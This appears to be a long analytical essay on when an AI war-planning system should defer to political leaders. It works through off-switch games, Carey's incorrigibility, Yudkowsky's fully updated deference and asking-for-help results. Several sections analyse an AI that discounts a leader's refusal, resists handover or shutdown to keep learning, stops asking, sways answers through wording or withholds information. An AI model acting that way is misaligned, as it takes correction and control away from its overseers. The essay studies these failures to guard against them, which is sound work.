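If the machine always waits for permission, a human with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and blocks the code. A human with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and lets it run. The average over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the pair can achieve. Always waiting does worse because even a perfectly rational human with version 1.0 would block legacy code that she would have wanted to run.

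The same thing can happen on the coast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the battery's crew is loading missiles, which the planner's drone can see and leaders cannot. The value of a strike depends on this as well as on leaders' aims:

| Leaders' aims | Crew loading (20%) | Crew idle (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ships first | +140 | +40 |
| Mainland first | +60 | −190 |

The averages across each row are still 60 and −140. Leaders who put the mainland first would accept a strike on a crew about to fire, but they will refuse if they know only that there is a battery. At p = 0.8, a planner that always asks averages 48, while one that strikes at once when it sees the crew loading, and otherwise asks, averages 50.4. If the planner can tell leaders that the crew is loading, they will all approve, so it can ask every time and still average 50.4, apart from any loss caused by the delay. The best remedy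 is to send the drone's picture with the question.

Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the machine can always wait without losing anything if it can tell the human everything it has observed, and that it never needs to wait if the human can tell it everything she knows.

Giving leaders only some of the information they lack can backfire by making the machine defer to them less. In a variant of the file example, there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code. When the human knows only the first digit of her version, the machine does best by waiting every time, for an average of 1. When she knows the full version, she can judge one type of code perfectly, so the machine waits for her on that type and runs the other without asking. The average rises to 1.33, even though the machine defers less often.

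Limited communication can have the same effect. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) includes a game in which the machine may observe one of two rare situations or a common one. If it can send no information, it always waits. If it can send one of two messages, it can tell the human which rare situation it has found, and act without asking in the common one. With three messages, it can again wait every time. With the published payoffs, a machine with two messages could do equally well by always waiting, but a small increase in one payoff breaks the tie. A military data link that carries only a short code could lead a planner to ask about unusual targets and strike ordinary ones without asking.

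Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They also point out that a payoff may leave out some of what people care about, so a plan that maximises it by avoiding the off switch isn't necessarily good for them. For example, leaders might gladly give up 2.4 points for the chance to decide on the loading crew themselves, but the battery's payoffs don't include any value for that chance.

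### Why a planner might not want to learn

Neth argues that a machine may fail to defer even when it is unsure what people want. One reason is that it may not value learning. Good's theorem covers only machines that maximise expected value and are certain to revise their beliefs correctly. Revising beliefs exactly is generally computationally intractable, and an advanced machine would probably know that its reasoning might go wrong. Neth writes that any such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

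Engineers may also give a machine a different decision rule on purpose, such as one that puts extra weight on the worst outcomes. Many leaders would want that in a war planner. Suppose the planner squares the probability of doing better than each bad outcome, so that a 94% chance of avoiding an unwanted strike counts as only 88%. At p = 0.4 and a 10% error rate, following the leader's answer is worth 13.2 in ordinary expected value but −8.5 under this cautious rule. The planner would therefore hold without asking, even if the answer were free, because it would strike after a "yes" and the rule gives heavy weight to the small chance that the "yes" is mistaken.

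Neth's other reason is that answers can mislead. In the hotel example, the assistant was 90% sure that Alice would like the booking, and asking her was worth only half a point more than booking at once. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, because of a bad connection or because she isn't honest with herself, the assistant should book without asking. At the same 90% confidence, the planner on the coast should ask as long as the error rate is below 21%, because an unwanted strike does much more harm than an unwanted booking. High stakes therefore give some protection against misleading answers, but not if the planner becomes even more confident.

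The value of asking also depends on whether the assistant must obey the answer. With a 2% error rate, asking has an expected value of 39.7 if the assistant must follow Alice's answer, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. If the assistant may ignore her answer, the expected value is exactly 40, because it will book regardless of what she says. Good's theorem still holds in that case, but Alice no longer has any control over the booking.

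Neth thinks this undermines the original purpose of the off-switch game. Engineers find it hard to write down people's goals, and the game was supposed to make doing so less important, because a machine uncertain about those goals would defer anyway. If people can answer wrongly, whether the machine defers depends on its initial beliefs about what they want, and those beliefs are presumably just as hard to get right.

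### Time pressure and machine advice

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers told them so.

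Seeing the system's verdict raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better still by always agreeing with it. They changed their answers on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second pairs. The difference may be partly because they made more mistakes at two seconds and so disagreed with the system more often.

Wrong verdicts from the system reduced people's accuracy by 44% of its earlier level at two seconds and by 31% at ten. This is good evidence that people struggle to catch a machine's errors. The evidence that haste makes this worse is weak, because the system made only two errors at each speed and the effect of time pressure on accepting them was not statistically significant.

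*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a robot advised people during a simulated drone operation. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had shown. The robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

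| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot disagreed | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People who were less confident were more likely to give way. The robot's manner made little difference. In the online experiment, people gave way to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of cases and to a machine that showed its verdict in a text box in 65.1%. The participants were not soldiers, and they were trying to remember a symbol that had appeared for less than a second. A prime minister should know her own war aims better than they knew the symbol, so these percentages probably overstate how easily a planner could sway her on those aims. They are more relevant to her view of the facts, about which she may have little information besides the planner's report.

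A much larger military study suggests the opposite. "Black Box Warfare" (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. Despite widespread fears of over-reliance, the researchers found strong evidence that people were averse to the system's advice, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the advice reduced the aversion.

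Experience with machines may not prevent over-reliance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences, and warns that over-reliance can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians' diagnoses followed a language model even when it was wrong. The review also warns that people may fail to act because a machine didn't prompt them. Leaders could likewise fail to act on any danger that the planner never raises.

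Nobody has run these experiments on heads of government. But since people err in both directions, a planner shouldn't assume one error rate for every answer. At p = 0.8, a 10% rate of mistaken refusals loses 4.8 on average, and a 10% rate of mistaken approvals loses 2.8. Officials who distrust machines will make more mistaken refusals, and those who trust them too much will make more mistaken approvals.

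### How the question shapes the answer

If a planner recommends a strike when it asks for approval, leaders may defer to it. Suppose the recommendation persuades 60% of the leaders who would otherwise have refused, roughly the rate at which Holbrook and colleagues' participants gave way, and changes no one else's answer. At p = 0.8, asking is worth 31.2 instead of 48, and the chance of an unwanted strike is 12%. A "yes" should raise p only to 0.87. A planner that assumed a 10% error rate in both directions would raise it to 0.97 and treat the approval as much stronger evidence than it is.

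This weakens the earlier case for proposing an action instead of asking an open question. The proposal was worth 37.3 and the open question 22.3, because leaders could answer the proposal quickly. If the proposal sways leaders this much, its value falls to 23.5 and it loses nearly all of its advantage.

The planner could reduce some of its influence on leaders without losing speed by describing the strike but not recommending it. It could also show its recommendation only after leaders have given a first answer or if they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures because these measures reduced over-reliance in a study of meal planning, but nobody knows whether they would work in a war room.

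The wording of a question can also affect the answer. "Shall I destroy the battery that threatens 300 sailors?" and "Shall I begin attacks on the enemy's mainland?" can both accurately describe the same strike. Staff could try both versions on leaders in exercises. If the answers differ, the difference shows how much the wording influences them, and a fixed format that always states both consequences would be safer.

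A list of options can mislead by leaving one out. Suppose the fleet could also withdraw out of range, which would be worth 30 whatever the leaders' aims. At p = 0.8, a planner that offers only the strike or a hold gets 48, while one that also offers withdrawal gets 54. The planner could also misread a leader's answer to the shorter list. If she cares most about the ships, she might refuse the strike because she would rather pull them back, and the planner would wrongly record that she puts the mainland first.

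A planner could also have a reason to withhold information from leaders. Garber and colleagues consider a human who draws no conclusion from the machine's choice to ask her. They prove that giving such a person more information can make the shared result worse, in which case the machine has an incentive to keep her less informed. Neth raises the related worry that a machine might try to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A planner that tries out different wordings and keeps the ones that win approval could do this without any intention to deceive.

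### When a planner treats a refusal as a mistake

A planner that discounts leaders' answers is judging the people who are supposed to supervise it, but there is a case for allowing this because leaders make mistakes. A planner that took every answer at face value would strike the wrong battery if someone misread a grid reference, and it would treat a garbled "yes" as approval.

But the planner's own errors affect how it judges leaders' reliability. If it has misunderstood what leaders want, it will be surprised when they refuse and may conclude that they are unreliable. Suppose that at p = 0.95 it thinks leaders are equally likely to have an error rate of 2% or 20%. Even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly, a single "no" raises the probability of the 20% rate from one half to 77%. The same "no" lowers p to 0.701, which is still just high enough to strike.

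A duty to obey a refusal would reduce the expected value only slightly in such a case. At p = 0.95 and a 12% error rate, always obeying has an expected value of 49.3, compared with 50 for striking regardless. If p should have been 0.6, obeying would be worth 25 and striking regardless would be worth −20. The duty therefore raises the expected value overall if the chance of a mistake this large is more than about 1.5%. Engineers could hardly rule out such a mistake for aims that leaders have never had to state.

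Obeying leads to greater losses when leaders really are unreliable. With a 20% error rate, the loss rises from 0.7 to 5.8. The planner can avoid some of this loss by telling leaders what they may have missed, such as that the crew is loading missiles, and asking them to confirm. If they refuse again after being told this, the refusal is much less likely to be a slip. Leaders may also have a right to make the decision even if they are mistaken, and their error rate doesn't determine whether they have that right.

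### Who should set the error rate

The planner shouldn't choose the estimate of leaders' error rate alone, because a higher estimate gives it more freedom to ignore them. Engineers and military staff lack the authority to choose it, as they do with the values of 60 and −140. Leaders have the authority, but few politicians would formally accept an estimate that they are wrong one time in ten.

Staff could try to estimate this error rate in exercises by putting proposals to leaders under realistic time pressure, going through the same proposals with them a day later, and counting how many answers they would change. The count would also include honest changes of mind. If leaders changed 10 answers out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. At p = 0.95, the planner's choice depends on whether the rate is above or below 11%. Narrowing the range to a few points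 would take a thousand or so questions, and leaders are unlikely to sit through that many.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest designing a machine's initial beliefs to favour deferring to people when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine that is less sure than it should be is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A war planner could limit this loss by using the leaders' assumed error rate as a reason to query a surprising "yes" before firing, but not as a reason to override a "no". Leaders would still lose some strikes they wanted, and a ship might be hit as a result, but setting the error rate too high would not take away their power to stop an attack.

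## How deference fades as the planner grows sure of leaders' aims

The planner has reason to defer to political leaders only because it is unsure of their aims. As it learns what they want, that reason weakens and it consults them less often, even if they never give a wrong answer.

Suppose the planner starts at p = 0.5 and then collects remarks by leaders, such as a minister's promise to sailors' families that the fleet comes first. Leaders who put their ships first are twice as likely to make each remark as leaders who put the mainland first. By Bayes' rule, each remark therefore doubles the odds that ships come first.

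| Remarks so far | Probability that leaders put ships first (p) | Value of an answer | Longest wait for which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30 | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 0.67 | 40 | 23 minutes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 28 | 6.9 minutes |
| 3 | 0.89 | 15.6 | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 | 0.97 | 4.2 | 2.5 seconds |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.1 | None |

The first remark makes an answer more valuable, because it brings p close to 0.7, where an answer is worth most. Above 0.7 an answer is worth 140(1 − p), which roughly halves with each further remark. After six remarks it is worth 2.2, less than the 4 that a question takes from leaders' attention, so the planner strikes without asking even if leaders could reply instantly. Even after seven remarks, there is a 1 in 129 chance that leaders would be appalled.

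This is reasonable if the remarks are as informative as the planner thinks and only one battery is at stake. But if the same question applies to ten batteries, after five remarks there is still a 3% chance that all ten strikes are unwanted. One answer is then worth 42, and after seven remarks it is still worth 10.9. The planner should also count strikes it expects to make later in the week.

### One speech counted five times

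Suppose the five remarks all repeat one speech, which a spokesman quoted, two ministers echoed and two newspapers printed. The planner has counted one piece of evidence five times, so it calculates p as 0.97 when it should be 0.67. As a result, it values an answer at 4.2 instead of 40, and striking without asking at 53.9 instead of −6.7.

A planner can create the repeats itself. Suppose it writes in its morning briefing that leaders put the fleet first, and a staff officer copies the sentence into the minutes of a meeting. If the planner later treats those minutes as a fresh remark from leaders, it doubles the odds again, though leaders have told it nothing new.

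The obvious remedy is to trace each remark to the occasion that produced it and count each occasion once. Where the planner can't tell, it could give each remark half its usual weight, so that two remarks together double the odds. Five remarks then bring p to 0.85, and an answer is worth 21. If the remarks were in fact independent, the question was still worth 4.2 and used 4 of leaders' attention, so asking it did no net harm. If they all came from one speech, the discount has prevented a bad strike. On a quiet day, a planner should discount generously. When many other questions are waiting, needless ones do more harm, so getting the weights right matters more.

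### What certainty does in the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same fading in the off-switch game. When the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve, its incentive to defer to a rational human shrinks to zero as the curve narrows. The incentive shrinks much faster than the uncertainty. If the planner's estimate of a strike's value to leaders has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 100, proposing the strike gains 19.8 over striking at once. The gain falls to 4.2 with a standard deviation of 50 and to 0.2 with one of 25.

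"The Off-Switch Game" shows in Corollary 1 that when a machine has no doubt left about what the human wants, proposing an action and waiting is a best move if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Even then, waiting only ties with what the machine would have done without asking, and any human error rate above zero makes waiting worse. Suppose the planner is certain that a strike is worth 60, and leaders wrongly refuse one time in 100. Waiting for them is worth 59.4 on average, so the planner should strike without asking. If it is certain that leaders don't want the strike, it should stand down without proposing it, because they might approve it by mistake.

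Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe in a footnote that even a machine that knows exactly what someone wants may need an off switch, because that person may know things the machine doesn't. For example, the planner may not know that the leaders' envoy is visiting the battery's commander this afternoon.

### A robot that obeys less as it learns

The off-switch game takes the machine's doubt about what the person wants as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how that doubt changes as a robot learns from the orders it receives. In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. The person's reward for an action is a weighted sum of the action's features, and only she knows the weights. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, and small mistakes are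 more likely than large ones.

For the planner, the features might be the safety of the ships and the absence of fighting on the mainland, and the weights would be how much leaders care about each.

Milli and colleagues compared a robot that always follows the latest order with robots that infer the weights from all past orders and then do whatever those weights favour. They proved that the best possible robot is one that infers the weights. On average, it never does worse than the blindly obedient robot, though it must sometimes disobey to do better. The two do equally well in every round only if the person never errs.

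In their simulations, with ten actions and ten features, the inferring robot obeyed less and less as it received more orders. Eventually it followed an order only when the order called for the best action. An erratic person had more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the robot took longer to learn what she wanted because her orders were poorer evidence of it.

The analysis so far assumes that the robot's list of features is right. Under that assumption, falling obedience is good news, because the robot disobeys when it understands what the person wants better than her latest order expresses it. A planner that queried a garbled grid reference would be doing the same thing.

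### When the model leaves something out

A misspecified model leaves out the truth, so more evidence can make it confidently wrong. Milli and colleagues tested this by giving some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could end up doing worse than a robot that followed every order blindly. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct features, but eventually gained the full benefit of their own judgment. It is therefore much safer for engineers to include too many features than too few.

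One reason is that some orders make no sense to a planner that knows only a few of the things leaders value. Suppose leaders tell the fleet to stay within range of the battery and hold its fire. They may want to keep the fleet visible to reassure an ally. But suppose the planner considers only the ships and the mainland, and assumes that leaders value both. Withdrawing would protect the ships better and leave the mainland unharmed, so no weights on those two features justify the order, and the planner will treat it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues point out that a robot in this position won't obey even the first order it receives.

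They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during an initial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each of those orders, it then works out which weights would best explain that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order with those weights. A robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the order most probable, should nearly always pass. If it often fails, its list of features is probably too short, and it obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

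*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that the test would miss. It can arise in a robot whose software treats two different actions as one. If a person always orders the better of the two, the robot records only that she ordered "the action", and its predictions of her orders look perfect. When it starts to act for itself, it can perform the worse one every time. A planner would have this fault if its records did not distinguish a warning shot into the sea beside the battery from a strike on the battery.

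Carey's main example is a sign error. A system must choose between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has mistyped a sign, in which case the system reads the −50 as +54 and takes the gamble whatever the person tells it. The person then gets the −50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the best possible outcome is 2, the person would be better off without the system.

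A shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides whether to respond to it, because a system that expects +54 has no reason to stop. In the battery example, the equivalent problem arises if an engineer drops the minus sign from −140. The planner then values the strike at 60 if leaders put their ships first and at 140 if they don't. No answer could change its choice, so it would value every question at zero and strike even after leaders refused.

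Carey explains that the theorems about deference assume the machine's beliefs respond correctly to evidence, and that an error in the reward function or the starting beliefs breaks this assumption. When he makes the system shut down on command regardless of its calculations, the person again gains 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can, and the expected result then becomes negative again. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this either, because it also makes a sound system shut itself down.

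He concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or avoid it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly gives safety its own objectives and ranks them above the task, so that the duty to stop doesn't depend on how sure the machine is.

### The problem of fully updated deference

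Carey's system fails because someone made a mistake in building it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty would fail to keep a capable machine deferential even if its reasoning worked as designed. The argument goes like this:

1. A machine thinks that any of three goals might be the right one, and believes that people know which it is.
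2. It begins to pursue one of them and sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button. It infers that this goal is wrong and that the right one is one of the other two.
3. If no compromise serves both remaining goals well, the machine prefers to shut down and let people pursue the right one, even if they are less capable than it is.
4. However, it has another option. It can avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself.
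5. For a capable machine, this is better than shutting down. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

In the battery example, suppose that at p = 0.8 leaders want to move the decision from the planner to their naval staff. The staff know what leaders want but work slowly, so a strike that leaders want is worth only 30 if the staff make the decision. The planner values handing over at 0.8 × 30 = 24, more than the 20 it expects from striking at once. But suppose it could keep control, spend three minutes reading the record of a cabinet meeting, and learn for certain which aim comes first. It would then expect 48 × e^(−0.3) = 35.6, so it would rather keep control.

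The planner in this example has learned nothing yet and is still at 0.8 when leaders ask it to hand over, but the prospect of learning is enough to make it prefer not to. As Yudkowsky argues, a machine that foresees that it will later stop deferring has a reason to protect its position now, so engineers can't count on a safe early period in which it is still unsure.

Yudkowsky argues that engineers can't preserve deference by making the machine believe it can't learn any more about the goal. The machine defers only because it believes that what people do reflects the right goal, which means it can learn the goal by watching them. If it thinks human behaviour carries no information about the goal, it has no reason to leave the decision to people. It will average over the goals it still considers possible and act like a machine with a fixed goal.

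Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. In their game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. They acknowledge that a machine with other sources might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. A war planner has many such sources, including minutes, speeches and the record of past crises.

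### If the planner has learned the right aims

In the naval staff example, if the planner really would learn the right aims in three minutes, leaders would do better to leave it in control, because that scores 35.6 on their own scale, against 24 otherwise. More generally, a planner that has correctly learned what its leaders want does them no harm by acting on it.

Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors, made a related argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. As long as more information might arrive, the machine would act cautiously and ask permission. It can also propose to keep observing. In the battery example, the planner could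 ask leaders for three minutes to read the cabinet record before anyone decides. Leaders who know their own aims would agree if that were the better plan.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops investigating when it expects to find no more evidence worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. The planner's figures support this. It stops asking after six remarks, when there is still a 1 in 65 chance that it has the leaders' aims backwards.

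The deeper difficulty is that the planner's starting model limits what it can learn. The planner can only shift probability among the aims its engineers allowed for, so if leaders' real aims are not among them, no amount of evidence will lead it there. Engineers want the planner to defer in case that model is wrong. If they knew a model that was sure to arrive at the right aims, they would have little need for deference. But if the planner defers only because it is uncertain, it will stop deferring once it has finished learning, even if it has learned the wrong aims. Astral Codex Ten doesn't pick a winner, but likewise concludes that the two men disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

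Russell also argued that a nearly right model would be good enough. If the machine pursues a goal that gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they will probably still be far better off than without it. This is convincing when the planner's estimate of a value is slightly off. If a wanted strike is worth 58 and the planner thinks it is worth 60, leaders will hardly ever notice. The argument is much less convincing when the model leaves out something leaders care about. If a strike would break up an alliance that leaders need, and the planner cannot represent alliances, it may count an outcome worth −140 as +60.

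Either way, the argument assumes a machine that is at least trying to satisfy people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that getting an AI to try is a hard, unsolved problem.

Yudkowsky's argument predicts that a planner will resist a handover and that it will stop asking questions. The second prediction is more urgent for a war planner because its conditions are easier to meet. To resist a handover, a planner must foresee its own learning and care about keeping control until it has learned. To stop asking, it only needs to have the wrong list of aims and to weigh the value of an answer against the drawbacks of asking, as it has done throughout the battery example.

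### Leaving room for aims nobody listed

The results of Milli and colleagues suggest that engineers could reduce the danger by giving the planner a longer list of possible aims. The engineers won't think of everything, but they can include a catch-all for unforeseen reasons against a strike.

Suppose the planner starts with a 45% chance that leaders put their ships first, a 45% chance that they put the mainland first, and a 10% chance that they care about the ships but would refuse a strike for another reason, such as the ally. In that last case too, a strike would do 140 worth of harm. Remarks about the fleet's importance are equally likely in that case and when ships come first. Five such remarks therefore almost eliminate the chance that the mainland comes first, but they don't help the planner tell the other two cases apart. The probability that leaders want the strike is then 0.80, and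 an answer is worth 28.3, compared with 4.2 for the planner that knew of only two aims. More such remarks can never bring the value of an answer below about 25.

The longer list also changes how much a refusal lowers the planner's estimate. Suppose leaders answer wrongly 10% of the time, and after five remarks they say no. The planner with two aims lowers its estimate only to 0.78, still high enough to strike, because its list includes no likely explanation for the refusal other than a mistake. The planner with the catch-all lowers its estimate to 0.30 and holds off.

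The drawback is that if the catch-all starts at 20%, with 40% for each of the other two aims, general remarks about the fleet can never raise the estimate above 0.67. The planner would then hold whenever it couldn't reach leaders, however often they had said publicly that their ships came first. Carey also points out that nobody can build a system that reasons exactly over every possible goal. Real systems rely on shortcuts, which can also leave out the true goal.

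Staff could set the size of the catch-all from experience. Before a war, they could give the planner a set of past proposals, have it predict which ones leaders approved, and count how often leaders had refused a proposal it was sure they wanted. If leaders had refused 10 out of 100 such proposals, a catch-all of around 10% would be reasonable. Staff could also use the refusals to find considerations missing from the list. However, the next crisis may involve a consideration that never came up in past ones, and this check would miss it.

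Some leaders may also have no ranking for the planner to learn. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who has to choose between two options she can't compare, and who may choose differently on different days. They prove that she will look irrational to a machine that assumes she has a complete ranking. Suppose leaders approve a strike on Monday and refuse an identical one on Thursday because they can't weigh sailors' lives against the risk of a wider war. A planner that assumes they have a complete ranking will conclude that they make mistakes, and will trust their next answer less. It should instead conclude that they need to decide each case themselves. Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that two options are incomparable. A planner should accept that answer from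 leaders and treat it as a reason to keep asking.

### Aims that change

So far the planner has assumed that leaders' aims stay the same while it learns them, which is unlikely in a war.

Suppose the planner has heard five remarks but thinks there is a 10% chance that leaders have since switched from one aim to the other. Its estimate falls from 0.97 to

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.876

The value of an answer rises from 4.2 to about 17, and it becomes worth waiting nearly three minutes for a reply instead of 2.5 seconds. No number of old remarks can undo this. Even if the planner had once been certain that ships came first, a 10% chance of a switch would make an answer worth 14. In general, if the chance of a switch is more than about 3%, an instant answer is worth more than the 4 that asking takes from leaders' attention.

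If the same 10% chance recurs every month and leaders make no new remarks, the planner's knowledge goes out of date quite quickly:

| Months since the fifth remark | Probability that leaders put ships first | Value of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 27.9 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 41.5 |

After four months the planner's estimate would have fallen below 0.7, so it would no longer strike without asking. New remarks would slow this down but not stop it. If leaders made one new remark in favour of the ships each month, the value of an answer, measured just after each remark, would settle at about 14.

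Allowing for changes in leaders' aims is the most attractive of these remedies. Leaders do change their minds, so the planner would have good reason to become less sure again, and engineers wouldn't have to pretend that it knows less than it does. This remedy also gives the planner a sensible time to ask. An election, a sunk ship, a ceasefire offer or a strike that killed civilians should each make the planner think it more likely that leaders' earlier remarks no longer apply.

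But someone still has to estimate how often aims change, and the history of one government offers few examples. A planner that assumes aims are steadier than they are will act on outdated wishes. One that assumes too much change will give too little weight to what leaders have already told it and ask them again, which will annoy them and may teach them to ignore its questions. Allowing for change also helps only if the planner can represent the new aim. If it can't, it will detect only that leaders' decisions have become harder to predict.

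### Asking less often and avoiding catastrophe

All three remedies keep the planner asking for longer, but leaders would also like a planner that needs to ask them less as the war goes on. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied whether a machine can ask for help less and less often and still avoid irreparable errors.

In this model, a machine faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the machine's overall chance of success is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up. A planner with a 99.9% chance of avoiding a wider war at each decision would have only a 37% chance of avoiding one over 1,000 decisions. The machine never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the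 mentor.

Plaut and colleagues show that for any machine that asks in a shrinking share of situations, there are cases in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as the series grows, even though the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. They construct these cases by dividing the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the machine find the right action in another. A machine that rarely asks will never have asked about most of the regions, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up. A war planner would face such a case on a coast where every harbour had its own political sensitivities, known only to leaders.

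They then prove that, under extra conditions, as the series grows the machine can bring both the share of situations in which it asks and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor towards zero. In outline, the machine usually follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks whenever the situation is too unlike any in which the mentor has shown it the action it intends to take. It also asks at random now and then, even in familiar situations, to check what it has learned.

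The conditions are these:

- The mentor's way of deciding stays fixed.
- It belongs to a family of decision rules that the machine knows in advance and that is simple enough to learn.
- An action that the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations.
- The machine can measure how similar two situations are.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to machines whose actions permanently change the situations they will face later, which is much closer to war. Their machine avoids catastrophe and also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor would. They acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

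The guaranteed rate of asking falls very slowly when situations have many features. With n features, the upper bound on the share of situations in which the machine asks shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many decisions with one feature and about four million times as many with ten. The machine may ask less often than the bound allows, and Plaut and colleagues expect that it could do much better if it began with records of past decisions, as a war planner would. Still, the proof does not show that a planner which weighs ten considerations will soon be able to manage without leaders.

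Their guarantee is also relative to the mentor, in this case the political leaders. If the leaders would blunder into a wider war, the planner may be about as likely to do so.

The proof's conditions also bring back the earlier problems. Leaders are not a fixed mentor if their aims shift after a ship sinks. The proof also doesn't apply if their real concerns fall outside the family of rules given to the planner. Similarity is hard to measure too, and Plaut and colleagues describe the reliable detection of unfamiliar situations as a major open problem. A planner that records a battery's range, crew and distance from the nearest village may rate the eleventh battery as almost identical to the ten leaders have already approved. If the eleventh stands on land the ally claims and the planner has no field for that, it will not detect the difference and will not ask.

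## Decisions that need leaders' permission, whatever the planner knows

A planner that doesn't ask about the eleventh battery is relying on its prediction of what leaders would say. Even if the prediction is right, leaders may never have given the planner the authority to strike. Similarly, a president's closest aide can't order a nuclear attack, even if the aide knows exactly what the president would decide.

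A planner that asks leaders can therefore get both information about their aims and permission to act. The value of information measures only the first, so the figures for the battery don't account for permission.

### Keeping permission apart from belief

The September 2026 framework in *Proactive Service Agents* gives an assistant two records. One is its belief about what the user wants, which any evidence can change. The other is a permission ledger, which lists the actions the user has authorised, what they apply to, their purpose and when the authority expires. Only verified consent, a verified change of scope or a verified withdrawal of consent can change the ledger. The assistant may guess that someone would be willing to give permission, but that guess changes only the belief.

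The assistant then chooses only among actions that pass two tests:

- The ledger permits the action.
- The probability that the action causes a loss greater than H is at most ε.

H is the point at which a loss becomes unacceptable, and ε is the largest chance of such a loss that the designers will tolerate. The assistant compares the values of the actions only after applying both tests, so a high value can't make up for missing permission. Doing nothing is always permitted, and asking for permission usually is too.

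Five remarks about the fleet brought the planner to p = 0.97, so it is nearly certain how leaders would answer. It still may not strike, because a minister's promise to sailors' families does not authorise a strike. This changes the value of asking, since without permission the planner can only hold, which is worth 0. A correct answer is therefore worth the full 60p.

| Probability that leaders put ships first (p) | Value of an answer if the planner may strike unasked | Value of an answer if it needs permission |
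|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 48 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 59.4 |

The planner now has more reason to ask as it becomes surer of leaders' aims. At p = 0.99, asking is worthwhile as long as the reply comes within about 27 minutes.

The permission test protects leaders from a faulty planner better than the loss test does. The loss test relies on the planner's own beliefs, so a planner whose engineer dropped the minus sign from −140 would pass it easily. The permission test doesn't depend on what the planner thinks leaders want, though the planner still has to recognise that the battery is on the mainland.

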